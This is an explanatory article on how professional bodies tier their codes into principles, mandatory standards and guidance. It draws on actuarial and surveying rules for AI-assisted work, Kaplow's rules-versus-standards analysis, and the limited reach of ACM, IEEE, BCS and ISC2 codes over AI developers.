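# Tiered professional codes and standards for AI development, and how they are enforced

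## Professional bodies, their codes and whom they bind

A professional code is a set of conduct rules that an organisation writes for the members of an occupation. Doctors, lawyers, accountants and surveyors work under such codes. Many of the codes have short principles at the top, mandatory standards beneath them, and guidance that members may depart from with good reason. The organisation is usually a professional body, which admits people to the occupation, sets standards for their work and disciplines those who fall short. Computing societies also have codes of this kind, and over the past decade companies, governments and engineering associations have written many more for artificial intelligence (AI). A code binds only people who have joined the body or are subject to the code by law, and its force depends on what they could lose by breaking it.

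### What makes an occupation a profession

The word "profession" has no settled definition. Lester (2025), in *Professional (self-)regulation and qualified status in the UK*, notes that people use it for anything from any paid career to a small elite of learned, self-governing occupations. Most accounts still share a few features. Members have a common body of knowledge that takes long training to acquire, and they must pass some test to join. They owe a duty to the public as well as to whoever pays them. A body made up at least partly of their peers can discipline them and, as a last resort, expel them.

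Definitions of a profession differ in emphasis. The Professional Standards Councils, the Australian statutory bodies that oversee professional standards schemes, quote a definition in *Professionalisation* (2021) that includes "some degree of monopoly rights" as well as examinations and disciplinary powers. The Australian Council of Professions' *What is a Profession?* emphasises ethics. It includes a code in its definition and says the code must demand more than a person's private morals would. It says only that professions "often" enforce these codes.

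Professions usually have codes because clients cannot check the work. A patient cannot judge an operation, nor can a house buyer judge a structural survey. In November 2016, a University of Oxford research project on AI ethics described this as a power gradient between professionals and everyone else, and interpreted the standard contents of codes (competence, honesty, avoidance of harm, a way to report violations) as attempts to offset it. The project also saw a risk that a code can become window dressing, because publishing one raises the profession's standing whether or not anyone follows it.

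Practitioners have organised most British professions themselves. In Lester's account, they form an association, agree on membership rules, and only gradually add a code, qualifications and a procedure for expelling members. Sometimes the state organises a profession instead, as it did with further education teachers, but in that case practitioners and employers resisted and the government partly retreated.

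### Licences, certificates, registers and charters

Two legal devices give a professional body power over people who would rather not belong to it: reserved work, which only approved people may lawfully do, and protected titles, which only approved people may use. Lester shows that either can exist without the other. British law allows only qualified people to audit company accounts, but anyone may use the title "accountant" or "auditor". It protects the title "architect" but reserves none of the work architects do.

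Licensing legally restricts certain work to approved people or firms, and it normally protects the title as well. The US Supreme Court upheld a state's power to license physicians in *Dent v. West Virginia* in 1889. Certification is voluntary. It gives the holder a title, but people without it may still do the work. Registration, in the American sense, is lighter still, requiring practitioners only to give the state their name, address and a description of their services before starting work. The first three rows below follow the National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), a guide for American state governments; the last follows Lester.

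| Form of control | Who grants it | Protects the title? | Reserves the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | A state regulator | Yes | Yes |
| Certification | The state or a private association | Yes | No |
| Registration (US sense) | The state, on notification | No | Yes, to those on the list |
| Chartered title (UK) | A chartered body | Yes | No |

A credential's name is an unreliable guide to how strictly it limits who may do the work. The National Governors Association gives the example of the "certified nurse aide", who must hold the certificate before working in a federally regulated nursing home, so the certificate is in substance a licence. In British medicine, "registration" means far more than putting one's name on a list. The practical way to classify a credential is by what happens to a person who does the work without it.

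Chartered status, which is mainly British, is formal state recognition of a professional body, granted in Britain through a royal charter. The Privy Council Office, which handles petitions for charters, says in *Applying for the grant of a Royal Charter* that a professional institution should represent a distinct profession, have most of the eligible people as members, require its corporate members to hold at least a first degree, and show sound finances and a record of achievement. It describes a charter as a form of government regulation, because the body afterwards needs official approval to amend its charter or by-laws. Lester thinks this oversight is very loose. A legal process for revoking a charter exists, but nobody has used it for over 150 years, and nobody has used it successfully since the reign of Charles II.

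A professional body that receives a charter cannot automatically award a chartered title to its members. Guidance from the Privy Council Office (2025) says that a body is generally expected to have held its charter for some years before it asks for that power. The body must then set requirements for candidates, usually a qualification at master's level or equivalent experience. It must also have a programme of continuing training, a complaints procedure and a disciplinary procedure. The government checks that the body can discipline its chartered members, such as engineers, but does not discipline them itself.

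### Codes of conduct, technical standards and law

A code of conduct sets out what a person or firm must do, such as keeping a client's confidence, declining work beyond their competence and reporting dangers. A technical standard sets requirements for a product or process, such as the load a beam must carry. Management-system standards do the same for how an organisation runs itself. The main example in AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. It covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, risk assessments, assigned responsibilities and internal audits through which an organisation controls its AI work.

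A company can hire an outside certifier to audit it against ISO/IEC 42001 and issue a certificate. The certificate attests to how the company manages AI but does not establish that a particular model is safe. It also does not apply to individual engineers, who cannot personally breach the standard as a surveyor can breach a code. Professional bodies also call their binding conduct rules "standards", which can cause confusion. A company may comply fully with ISO/IEC 42001 without having accepted any of those rules.

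Law differs from both because it binds people whether or not they have joined or signed anything. The three overlap. A statute can require people to meet a technical standard, and can give legal effect to a professional body's register, as in medicine. But Lester finds that British governments have been reluctant to create professional regulators unless the public interest is clear and self-regulation is weak or failing. They more commonly write rules for an activity that apply to whoever carries it out, which is the normal approach in construction.

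### Individuals and firms

Many codes bind individuals. The General Medical Council (GMC), the statutory regulator of British doctors, registers people, and doctors answer to it whoever employs them. Other bodies, such as the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), regulate both individuals and firms. RICS's *Disciplinary Panel Hearing* (2024) records a case against a member and her company, EW Estates Ltd, before a panel of two lay people and one surveyor. The panel found the charges proven, as Property Industry Eye's *Estate agency struck off by RICS for misconduct* reported. RICS regulated both the member and the company, so the panel could sanction each of them. It expelled the member and removed the company from the register of regulated firms.

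Whether a code binds individuals or firms matters most in large organisations, where the person with the professional duty may not be the one who makes the decision. Lester writes that managers in such organisations tend to erode professionals' independence, so the employer's idea of acceptable practice can conflict with the profession's. A code for individuals then places the duty on an employee who may lack the authority to carry it out. Binding the firm would place the duty on the organisation that makes the decision, but this works only if the firm has agreed to the code or the law imposes it.

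### What a surgeon, a surveyor and a machine-learning engineer lose

Expulsion is the heaviest sanction a professional body has, and its cost varies enormously from one occupation to the next.

In Britain, a surgeon whom a tribunal has struck off must stop practising and wait five years before applying to return. The GMC's *Unregistered practice* states that practising medicine without registration and a licence is against the law, and that the GMC may refer offenders to the police. Under Part VI of the *Medical Act 1983*, as in force in April 2010, an unlicensed person cannot sue for a medical fee, subject to exceptions such as work within the public health services. That person also cannot hold a post as a surgeon in the armed forces, a prison or almost any hospital, or sign a valid medical certificate where a statute requires one. Falsely using the title "surgeon" is a criminal offence.

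An expelled chartered surveyor can still work as a surveyor but can no longer use the title "chartered" or the letters MRICS or FRICS. These are reserved for the institution's members and fellows, according to RICS's *What is a chartered surveyor*. "Surveyor" on its own is not a protected title in Britain, so anyone may use it, according to the property firm Savills' *What's the difference between a Chartered Surveyor and a Surveyor*. The Department for Business and Trade's *UK regulated professions and their regulators*, updated in May 2025, does not include surveyors, though it includes farriers, slaughterers and ships' cooks.

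Yet losing membership can do severe harm. Lester says surveying is held together by "private ordering", meaning that the profession has persuaded clients, employers and other interested parties such as banks and insurers that they do better with a member than without one. He counts surveying among the professions most successful at this. In The Negotiator's *Surveying firm chief loses appeal against RICS expulsion*, the head of a London firm whom RICS expelled says that new business "halved overnight" once the disciplinary panel's decision became public in 2023, and that he had to make nearly all his staff redundant. This is his own account, and he was contesting the decision. Another expelled member told the same outlet, in *Surveyor expelled from RICS for ‘dishonesty and lack of integrity’*, that his business had never registered with RICS and that he had never meant to become chartered.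 Expulsion presumably does less harm when clients did not come for the credential.

Machine-learning engineers, who design and train the statistical models behind modern AI, have the least to lose from expulsion. In Britain they might belong to BCS, the chartered body for computing, whose *Bye-laws of the British Computer Society* (2014) divide members into chartered, professional and ordinary classes. In America they are more likely to belong to the Association for Computing Machinery or the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Expulsion from any of these bodies ends the membership and any title that depends on it, but the engineer can keep doing the same work unless the employer objects. The British list of regulated professions does not include software or AI work.

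Private arrangements do not fill the gap in AI as they do for surveyors. Lester observes that large organisations sometimes set their own qualification requirements, bypassing professional status where the law does not demand it. AI companies can hire on degrees, publications and previous work without asking about membership, so an engineer can work in AI without joining a professional body that could expel them. The Oxford project said in 2016 that AI is such a wide field that its developers need not have links to any accredited professional body.

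### The companies at the frontier

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual American examples are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Legislators define the category more precisely, by computing power, revenue or both. California's frontier AI statute of 2025 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and imposes its heavier duties only on those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

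Neither these companies nor the engineers and researchers who do the work need a professional body's permission to train or release a model, though all of them are subject to ordinary law and a growing number of AI statutes. The person who decides how to train a model needs no licence or professional title, whereas in Britain the auditor who signs the company's accounts does work reserved by law, and a contract security guard at its door needs a licence.

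Proposals to license AI engineers would change that for individuals, but not necessarily for their employers. Whether the professional model can work for AI development depends on how the three tiers of principles, standards and guidance operate where a body has power over its members, whether rules written for individual practitioners suit a few very large companies, and who could enforce those rules on a company that has no membership to lose.

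## Principles, mandatory standards and guidance: how the tiers work

The three tiers of a professional code differ in how specific and binding they are. Principles apply to everything a member does, mandatory standards set specific requirements that members can be disciplined for breaching, and guidance is advice. Two British chartered bodies, one for actuaries and one for surveyors, publish enough about their systems to show how the tiers fit together.

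Three things indicate a document's tier: the verbs it uses, who approves it and how, and what happens to a member who departs from it. They are more reliable than the title, because one body's "standard" may include optional advice, while another's "guidance" may be compulsory. "Must" normally marks a duty without exceptions, "should" a duty that a member can justify not following, and "may" a suggestion or a permission. If the three indicators conflict, the consequence matters most, because a member who can lose a professional title for ignoring a document has to treat it as binding.

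### The actuaries' system

Actuaries estimate the cost of uncertain future events, such as how long the members of a pension scheme will live. Their chartered body in the UK, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), sets out its top tier in *The Actuaries' Code* (2025). The code is a few pages long and has six principles: integrity, competence and care, impartiality, compliance, speaking up, and communication. The second principle reads: "Members must carry out work competently and with care." The IFoA adds more specific duties, called "amplifications", under each principle. One requires members to have the right knowledge and skill for a piece of work, and another requires them to consider whether they need a specialist's help. Members must comply with both the principles and the amplifications.

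The Code applies to students and retired members as well as practising actuaries. It also covers conduct outside work that could reasonably reflect on the profession. In its *Guidance to support the principles and amplifications in the Actuaries' Code* (2025), the IFoA explains that the law can override the Code but a contract with a client or employer cannot.

Most of the Code uses "must", but some important duties use "should". The Code says members "should" respect confidentiality because the law sometimes requires them to disclose what they know. Members "should" speak up about unethical or unlawful conduct, but they "must" report apparent misconduct by another member to the IFoA. A principle can therefore be less strict than a specific duty under it, so the verb alone does not show which tier a provision belongs to.

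The middle tier consists of Actuarial Profession Standards (APSs). Some cover one field, such as pensions or general insurance, and others cover all actuarial work. An APS can make the Code more specific. Under the Code, a member must not act where there is an unreconciled conflict of interest. The IFoA's *APS P1*, whose fourth version took effect in March 2023, applies this rule to an actuary who advises a pension scheme's trustees and whom the employer then asks for advice on funding the same scheme. The actuary should presume that the conflict is irreconcilable, and may depart from that presumption only exceptionally, after weighing the circumstances.

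The bottom tier is guidance, which adds no obligations to those in the Code and the standards. The IFoA also publishes quizzes, case studies and articles as educational material. Members who do technical work in the UK must also meet standards written by the Financial Reporting Council, the British regulator for accounting, audit and actuarial work. The IFoA enforces these standards.

The IFoA's three tiers differ in how their texts are changed, although a single board oversees them all. The IFoA (2020) said that a new standard, or a substantive change to a standard or the Code, would ordinarily go to full public consultation. It also promised impact assessments, normally at least a month's notice, and a review of standards at least every three years. Minor amendments can go through with informal consultation or none. Even so, when the board proposed only minor changes to its standard on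 checking work, the IFoA consulted from June to October 2025, and the new version took effect in January 2026.

Breaching the Code or a standard can lead to a finding of misconduct, but not automatically. The IFoA defines misconduct as behaviour that falls "significantly short" of what other members or the public might reasonably expect. Investigators must therefore establish what the member did, whether it breached a professional obligation, and whether the breach was serious enough to count as misconduct. An actuary who sends one late or unclear letter may breach the communication principle without committing misconduct.

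### The surveyors' system

RICS has a similar arrangement but divides the tiers differently. Its Rules of Conduct are the top tier. The current edition, in force since February 2022, has five rules, all of which use "must". One requires members and firms to provide good-quality and diligent service. The rules bind regulated firms as well as individual members, whereas the actuaries' Code binds only individuals.

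The middle tier consists of professional standards. RICS divides these into conduct standards, which apply to all members and regulated firms, and sector standards for particular kinds of surveying. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out the definitions that RICS uses. Members must comply with a professional standard, but it may contain both mandatory requirements, marked by "must", and recommended best practice, marked by "should". RICS accepts that a member may have an alternative to the recommended practice that achieves the same or a better outcome.

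The bottom tier at RICS is practice information, which includes checklists, toolkits, definitions and research, but no explicit recommendations. The actuaries' guidance, by contrast, suggests ways of meeting a duty. Surveyors will often find that kind of advice in the "should" provisions of a professional standard, so a single RICS document can contain both binding and advisory text.

A Standards and Regulation Board governs standard-setting at RICS. In disciplinary proceedings, RICS takes relevant professional standards into account when it decides whether a member or firm acted appropriately and with reasonable competence. RICS also expects judges to consider them, so a surveyor who ignores a standard may find it harder to defend a negligence claim even if RICS takes no action.

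| Tier and text | Verb | Approval | Effect of departing from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuaries' principles: the Code | Mostly "must", some "should" | IFoA board, usually after public consultation | Misconduct if the member falls significantly short |
| Actuaries' standards: APSs | "Must" and "should" | Same board, usually after public consultation | Same test |
| Actuaries' guidance | Advice and suggestions | Same board | No breach in itself, but it may count as evidence |
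| Surveyors' principles: Rules of Conduct | "Must" | RICS Standards and Regulation Board | Possible discipline |
| Surveyors' professional standards | "Must" and "should" | Same board | RICS weighs it in proceedings; courts probably will too |
| Surveyors' practice information | Neither requirements nor explicit recommendations | RICS, within the same framework | No breach in itself |

"Should" can also vary in strength between bodies. The IFoA presumes that members will comply but allows them to justify an exception. In the Society of Actuaries in Ireland's *ASP PA 2*, "should" can mean that a member must comply unless the requirement is inappropriate or disproportionate, and any departure must still be consistent with the standards of behaviour the profession expects. An actuary working in both countries would need to check which definition applied.

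### Comply or explain, and guidance in a disciplinary hearing

"Comply or explain" means that people either follow a provision or explain why they did not. It is best known from corporate governance, where British listed companies have worked under it since the 1990s. Professional bodies use the same idea whenever they write "should".

The explanation can be private or public. The IFoA's *APS X2*, the standard on checking work, requires members to be able to justify their approach if someone reasonably asks, so they can keep their reasons on file until then. The IFoA's *APS L1*, in the version that took effect in April 2024, goes further for senior actuaries at life insurers. They should pay due regard to generally accepted actuarial practice, which is not itself mandatory, but if they adopt a significantly different practice, they must disclose why. "Significant" refers to the effect on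 the results, so a large change of method with a trivial effect needs no disclosure.

Private justification takes less effort and protects confidential work, but the reasons are examined only if someone asks for them. Disclosure lets the people who rely on the work judge the reasons at the time.

Guidance works in a similar but less strict way. The IFoA lets members depart from the approach its guidance suggests if their conduct is reasonable and they can explain and justify it. A panel could not properly discipline a member merely for departing from the guidance, because the guidance imposes no duty. The charge has to rest on an obligation, such as the duty to work competently and with care. The panel may then use the guidance to help decide what competent and careful work would have involved.

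Following the guidance does not guarantee a defence either, because a member might follow every suggestion and still overlook an obvious error. A member might also depart from the guidance for a good reason and do better work as a result. In 2020 the IFoA said that the weight of guidance in a misconduct case would depend on its nature and status. The IFoA has since replaced the disciplinary scheme it was describing, but its 2025 guidance still says that panels may consider such material. A member who departs from published advice without recording a reason will probably find it harder to persuade a panel that the decision was careful.

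### Guidance that members must follow

The word "guidance" is especially misleading in the rules for British tax advisers. Several tax and accountancy bodies share *Professional Conduct in Relation to Taxation* (PCRT), which contains fundamental principles, such as integrity and objectivity, and standards for tax planning. In January 2026 one of these bodies, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), issued *Topical guidance covering the application of PCRT*, about the ethical use of AI tools. ACCA calls PCRT itself "the main PCRT guidance", yet warns that members who do not follow its principles may face disciplinary proceedings.

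The Chartered Institute of Taxation and the Association of Taxation Technicians are even more direct. *The evolution of artificial intelligence*, a Tax Adviser article by the two bodies' professional standards officer, describes their *Professional Rules and Practice Guidelines* as expanding on the principles with "related guidance which members must comply with". This guidance belongs in the mandatory tier because of both the verb "must" and the consequence.

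ACCA's document on AI is harder to classify because some of its statements are more binding than others. It repeats duties from PCRT, such as the duty to have proper regard for technical and professional standards. It also gives advice, mostly in softer language. Members "may consider" mentioning AI-enabled software in a client's engagement letter, and "should consider" keeping the prompts they gave the tool. Staff "should" tell senior colleagues when they have used AI.

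ACCA also advises members to review AI output as sceptically as they would a junior colleague's work, and to confirm that any cases in it exist. It cites *Harber v HMRC*, a 2023 tax tribunal case in which a taxpayer relied on decisions that an AI system had invented. An adviser who made the same mistake would risk discipline for failing to show competence and due care. The advice to check citations would help establish that failure, but it would not be the rule the adviser had broken. Members have to work out the tier of each clause separately, because a clause that repeats a PCRT duty binds them even in a document called "topical guidance".

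### One duty through all three tiers

RICS published its standard on AI in September 2025, and it took effect on 9 March 2026. The standard lets readers follow a single duty from principle to advice, that of checking whether an AI system's output is reliable enough to use.

The starting point is the general rule that surveyors must provide good-quality and diligent service. Although the rule does not mention AI, it covers work done with AI. Even before the AI standard existed, a surveyor who copied a false AI-generated statement about a roof into a client's report would have had a problem under this rule. But the rule does not specify how much checking is enough or what evidence of it the surveyor should keep.

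Pullinger and Rowlands answer those questions in the professional standard. The duty applies when an output has a "material impact" on a surveying service. Their examples include a summary of documents that a surveyor relies on in a report, and a recommendation about which part of a building to inspect for a fault. The surveyor or firm must use professional judgement to decide whether the output is reliable, and must put the decision in writing. The record has to give:

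- any relevant assumptions
- the main concerns about reliability, including the underlying data, and the reason for each
- whether anything could reduce each concern
- the effect on the output's overall reliability, with a conclusion on whether the surveyor can reasonably use it for its intended purpose

A named and appropriately qualified surveyor must prepare or supervise the record and accept responsibility for using the output. If the output is found unfit for its purpose, the surveyor or firm must tell the client in writing and give the reasons or a summary of them.

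Suppose a surveyor uses an AI tool to summarise ten years of maintenance records for an office block. In their own written record, the surveyor might note an assumption that the files are complete and a concern that the tool misread some handwritten pages about the roof. They could reduce that concern by reading those pages. They might then record that the summary is reliable enough to plan an inspection but not to replace one. If a dispute arose later, RICS or a court could examine this reasoning instead of relying on the surveyor's memory of having taken care.

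When a firm uses automation to produce a large volume of outputs, RICS does not generally expect a written decision on each one. The firm must instead check random samples at regular intervals, and it remains accountable for every output.

The last tier is advice, such as the supporting information RICS provides to help members decide whether an output has a material impact. In an article on the standard, RICS also advises surveyors to use their judgement in framing the task for the AI system and in taking responsibility for the result. Failing to follow that advice would not in itself be a breach, whereas omitting the written record breaches a mandatory requirement even if the output turns out to be correct.

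The actuaries handle the same problem with a less detailed middle tier. Under *APS X2*, members must consider whether someone else should review their work, and should arrange a review to the extent that it is appropriate and proportionate. Relevant factors include the work's difficulty, its importance and the likelihood of error. The IFoA's guidance, *Review of Actuarial Work* (2026), applies this to a hypothetical insurer whose finance director wants generative AI to replace data checking and the setting of assumptions. The director thinks that once the tool has been tested, the company can rely on it without the previous human checks. The IFoA advises that the actuary remains responsible for the work whatever tool produces it, and must still consider whether a review is appropriate.

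Both bodies make a human professional answer for AI-assisted work. RICS prescribes the contents of a record, so a missing check is easier to prove. The IFoA asks for a decision that the actuary can defend, which gives members more room to match the review to the work but leads to more argument about whether they chose well.

### Professionals who use AI, and companies that supply it

The RICS standard (Pullinger and Rowlands) mainly binds professionals who use AI systems. It applies to AI developers only if they are RICS members or regulated firms, and a short section sets out their duties. Before general deployment, these developers must record what the system is for, its risks and benefits, and other ways of doing the same task. They must also assess the system's sustainability, involve a diverse range of stakeholders, and have processes for assessing the quality of their data.

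An outside AI supplier has none of these duties. Before buying a system that will materially affect its services, a regulated firm must ask the supplier in writing about matters such as the training data, known risks of bias, legal compliance and the supplier's liability. If the supplier provides little or no information, the firm must record the resulting risks in its risk register. RICS can discipline the firm for failing to ask, but it cannot make the supplier answer. A supplier might face commercial pressure if enough customers ask the same questions, though a small surveying firm has little bargaining power with a large AI company.

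### Why bodies divide their rules

Bodies use tiers partly because one document cannot easily be short, precise and adaptable. In a board paper on actuaries' duties on climate change, the IFoA (2021) considered a separate standard for duties that ought to be mandatory but seemed too specific for a general Code. One example was how to tell clients about climate-related risks. A middle tier lets a body impose such duties without filling its code with provisions for every subject.

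The board did not create the new standard. After a consultation in 2022, the IFoA reported differing views on changing its rules and noted that the industry's understanding was still developing. It concluded that the existing Code already covered climate-related work, issued an alert to remind members of this, and added no mandatory requirements. The board then chose to develop non-mandatory guidance. This lower tier let it publish something while good practice was unsettled, without imposing new duties on actuaries who did not want them.

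Another reason for professional bodies to keep their codes general is that more exact wording gives a member's lawyer more room to argue about whether the conduct fits it. Australia's Actuaries Institute cut the number of detailed rules in its code partly to stop disciplinary cases from becoming "bogged down in technical legal argument".

Some features of a tier system are not deliberate, however. In a review of its framework, the IFoA explained that its mix of mandatory and non-mandatory documents had developed incrementally, in response to public protection concerns and changes in the market and regulation. A body may have a separate document because of an old controversy rather than a view about how best to make rules.

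### When a detailed rule is worth writing

The economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow gave the best-known general account of this choice in *Rules versus Standards* (1992), but he uses "standard" differently from professional bodies. For Kaplow, a "standard" is a vague requirement, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, and a "rule" is a specific one, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. His "standards" therefore correspond to a professional body's principles, and his "rules" to the specific requirements in its mandatory standards.

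Kaplow argues that rules and vague requirements differ mainly in when someone works out what the law requires. The drafters of a rule do most of this work before anyone acts, whereas a vague requirement leaves each person to predict what a court or panel will decide, and the court or panel to settle the matter afterwards. Detailed rules therefore cost more to draft but less to interpret and apply. Drafters pay for the detail once, but people save on advice and adjudication every time the question arises, so Kaplow concludes that the number of cases is crucial.

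In simplified form, a detailed rule is worth writing when

*D* < *N* × *s*

where *D* is the extra cost of drafting it, *N* is the number of cases in which people would use it, and *s* is the average saving per case. A "case" here includes an ordinary decision about how to act as well as a disciplinary hearing.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a detailed rule on recording AI outputs costs a professional body £200,000 more to draft than a general duty of care, but saves £50 each time a member or panel has to work out what the duty requires. The rule breaks even at 4,000 cases. Across 20,000 cases it saves £1 million. Across 500 cases it saves only £25,000, and the body would do better to keep the general duty.

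The argument fits the RICS standard reasonably well. Many surveyors will face the same question about AI outputs many times, so it makes sense for RICS to decide once what a record should contain. The reasoning behind the allowance for high-volume work is similar, because writing a full record for every automated output could take more effort than it saved. An unusual conflict of interest may arise only a few times and take a different form each time, so a general duty of impartiality is more efficient there than a detailed rule.

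Kaplow adds that if advice about a vague duty is expensive, some people will act without it and guess wrongly. More of them may comply with a rule they can understand without paying much for advice. He also points out that specific rules need not be crude, because how specific a requirement is in advance is a separate question from how many circumstances it takes into account. Drafters can write a rule with many exceptions, and a panel can apply a vague duty simplistically.

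### Evasion, outdated rules and fair notice

The formula leaves out some drawbacks of detailed rules, such as that people can arrange their conduct to fall just outside the wording. The RICS standard may have this weakness. A member or firm that decides its use of AI will have a material impact must record that decision and the reasons for it, but the standard doesn't require a record of a decision that the impact will not be material. A firm that wanted to avoid the paperwork could classify its outputs as immaterial and leave little evidence of how it reached that view. The general duty of diligent service would still apply, which is one reason to keep a principle above the detailed requirement.

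A rule can also become outdated. RICS surveyed members about AI until September 2024 and, according to its timetable, at one point hoped to publish the standard in May 2025. The standard took effect in March 2026, about eighteen months after the survey closed. A provision about a particular AI technique could have lost much of its value in that time. RICS reduced this risk by confining the standard to conduct. *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies* (Ward, 2026) explains that the standard sets requirements without technical detail and that RICS will review it regularly.

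Detailed rules make the most sense where the same question arises often and the right answer changes slowly. In the invented example, suppose the 20,000 cases come evenly over five years, but changes in technology force a full rewrite every year at the same cost. Each edition then covers only 4,000 cases and just breaks even. If the rule is also wrong for one case in ten, and each error costs £300, the average saving per case falls from £50 to £20, and an edition would need 10,000 cases to pay for itself.

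Principles are still not sufficient on their own. A member who faces expulsion for failing to act "with care" can fairly object that nobody explained beforehand what care required. This objection is much stronger when competent members would have disagreed about what to do than when the conduct is flagrant, such as inventing data. The IFoA's misconduct test partly addresses it by limiting discipline to conduct that falls significantly short of reasonable expectations, but this also leaves some breaches of the Code unpunished.

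Specific requirements give better notice than principles do. A surveyor can find out before starting a job that a written reliability decision is compulsory, and a panel can easily check whether one exists. A panel's published decisions can give later members some notice of what a principle requires in practice, as Kaplow observes of court precedents. The first member charged on a new question has no such decision to rely on.

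## Codes for computing and AI practitioners, and whether they change behaviour

Most of the codes available to people who build AI consist of general principles. The main ones come from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing researchers and practitioners; the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), its counterpart in engineering; BCS, the British chartered body; and ISC2, which certifies cybersecurity professionals and launched a new code in February 2026. All four codes apply to individuals, so none binds an AI company. Joining these bodies is also optional, so following their codes is "essentially voluntary", in the words of Edinburgh Napier University's *Professional Codes of Ethics*, which is written for students.

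### Duties that bear on AI development

ACM's code deals with machine learning most directly. It has 25 principles in four sections. One principle requires members to evaluate computer systems and their impacts thoroughly, including possible risks. For machine learning systems, the code adds that "extraordinary care should be taken to identify and mitigate potential risks", a passage that *ACM’s Code of Ethics Offers Updated Guidelines for Computing Professionals* highlighted when the current version appeared. Under the code, if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers should reassess it frequently in use or not deploy it.

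That last sentence is demanding for anyone who trains a general-purpose model, because nobody can foresee everything its users will do with it. But ACM does not define "extraordinary care", say how often to reassess the risks, or specify who decides that they are too unpredictable, so two competent engineers could reach opposite conclusions about the same release.

Other ACM principles are easier to apply. ACM says computing professionals should fully disclose a system's capabilities, limitations and potential problems to the appropriate parties, and it treats fabricating data and making deliberately misleading claims as violations. A researcher who knowingly inflated a model's test results would find it hard to argue that these principles didn't apply.

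The IEEE code is shorter, with ten clauses under three headings. Members agree "to hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" and to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". The code's only explicit reference to AI is a duty to improve people's understanding of new technologies, "including intelligent systems". An engineer could fulfil that duty by giving a public lecture on chatbots while working on an unsafe chatbot, so the general safety clause matters more for AI development.

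BCS lists 21 duties, all introduced by "You shall", and none mentions AI. The duty closest to a developer's daily work is not to "misrepresent or withhold information on the performance of products, systems or services". An engineer who showed a customer only the tests that a model had passed would probably breach it. But the duty has an exception for members lawfully bound to keep the information confidential, and many employees of AI companies have signed confidentiality agreements.

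ISC2's *Code of Professional Conduct* names AI, quantum computing and blockchain as technologies that security professionals should help their organisations adopt safely. Before implementing them, professionals should "advocate for initiatives that establish governance measures", such as due diligence, security controls, bias reduction and staff training. A professional who argues for these measures complies with this provision even if the organisation rejects them. The code suits an AI company's security staff, who protect its models and data from theft, better than it suits the researchers who train the models.

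### Members, complaints and the workplace

ACM's code binds its members, including people who have joined only a special interest group. The August 2022 version of ACM's enforcement procedure allows penalties ranging from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, including bans on attending conferences and on publishing in ACM's journals and proceedings. A publishing ban could hurt an academic AI researcher more than losing membership, but it would have little effect on an engineer whose employer does not care about publications.

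ACM expects members to follow its code in all their professional activities, but its chief executive and the chair of its ethics committee can decline any complaint. One ground ACM gives is that another organisation has "a more substantial interest" in the matter. A complaint about how a member tested a model at work could easily qualify, because the employer has an obvious interest. ACM may also decline or postpone a case that is the subject of legal action or a government investigation, which would cover many of the most serious AI incidents.

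If a contested case reaches ACM's governing council, the council decides whether a violation more likely than not occurred. A sanction then needs the votes of three-quarters of all council members. In some cases the accused member can agree to have a panel of three hear the case instead. ACM has since given appeals to a separate committee. ACM keeps proceedings as confidential as it reasonably can, although it may announce the result to members. This confidentiality makes it difficult for other members to learn from earlier cases what "extraordinary care" requires.

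Few people use the procedure. Between the code's revision in 2018 and early 2023, ACM received about five to ten complaints a year under it, of which two to five were within scope and had enough evidence to investigate. Those figures could reflect good conduct, but they could equally reflect members not knowing about the procedure or not expecting it to help with a problem at work.

IEEE can also discipline its members. Its bylaws provide for expulsion, suspension, loss of a membership grade and censure (IEEE, 2022). Its policies also let it bar someone from IEEE leadership positions, temporarily or permanently. In a decision published by FindLaw, a New York appeal court found that IEEE had followed its own procedures after members complained about another member.

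IEEE's reporting line covers only its own business and activities, such as conferences, publications and the drafting of standards. IEEE says it will not accept reports about other organisations, "including the employers of members", and advises members with such concerns to consult their employer or find their own counsel. The code requires an engineer at an AI company to disclose factors that might endanger the public, but IEEE will not accept a report that the company is hiding such a danger. A complaint about the engineer's own work there would probably be excluded too, because the reporting line covers only conduct connected with IEEE activities.

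Every BCS member signs its code, according to BCS's *Advancing standards, skills and careers across the AI community*, and BCS has a disciplinary procedure for breaches. It also awards Chartered IT Professional (CITP) status, which is open to people who work with AI. BCS says the CITP standard "now recognises AI expertise" and confirms that a holder can build and work with AI safely, ethically and competently. This description is promotional, and BCS offers no comparison between chartered and unchartered developers to support it.

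CITP is a voluntary certification, but it could give BCS more influence over AI developers than ordinary membership does. Someone who passed an assessment to earn a title has more to lose than someone who only paid a subscription, if employers or customers value the title. A government department buying an AI system could, for example, require a chartered professional to lead the supplier's testing. Without such demand, an AI company has no particular reason to prefer chartered applicants.

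### ISC2's code without enforcement

On 24 February 2026, ISC2 launched a new code, which it presented as a standard for all cybersecurity practitioners, including non-members, whatever their location, experience or certification (ISC2, 2026). A volunteer task force drafted the code, nearly 1,400 professionals contributed, and the board approved it. ISC2 compared it to the codes of accounting, finance, healthcare and law.

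Those professions can punish people who break their codes. In IT Brew's *ISC2 debuts code of conduct for cybersecurity profession*, ISC2's chief operating officer, Casey Marks, said that "there is not a specific compliance or enforcement mechanism" for the new code and that members would debate how they wanted to be held accountable. In the same article, Jonathan Weissman, who teaches cybersecurity at the Rochester Institute of Technology, welcomed the code but wished it included consequences for violations.

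ISC2 had announced no such mechanism by late November 2026, but it had published more advice. In July it issued its *Practice Guides*, which list good and bad practices under four of the code's headings. On 19 August it launched a course of about 100 minutes on applying the code, free to members and $80 for others. People who complete it earn two continuing professional education credits (ISC2, 2026). ISC2 has also added fictional case studies, which it says are not meant to lead readers to one correct answer.

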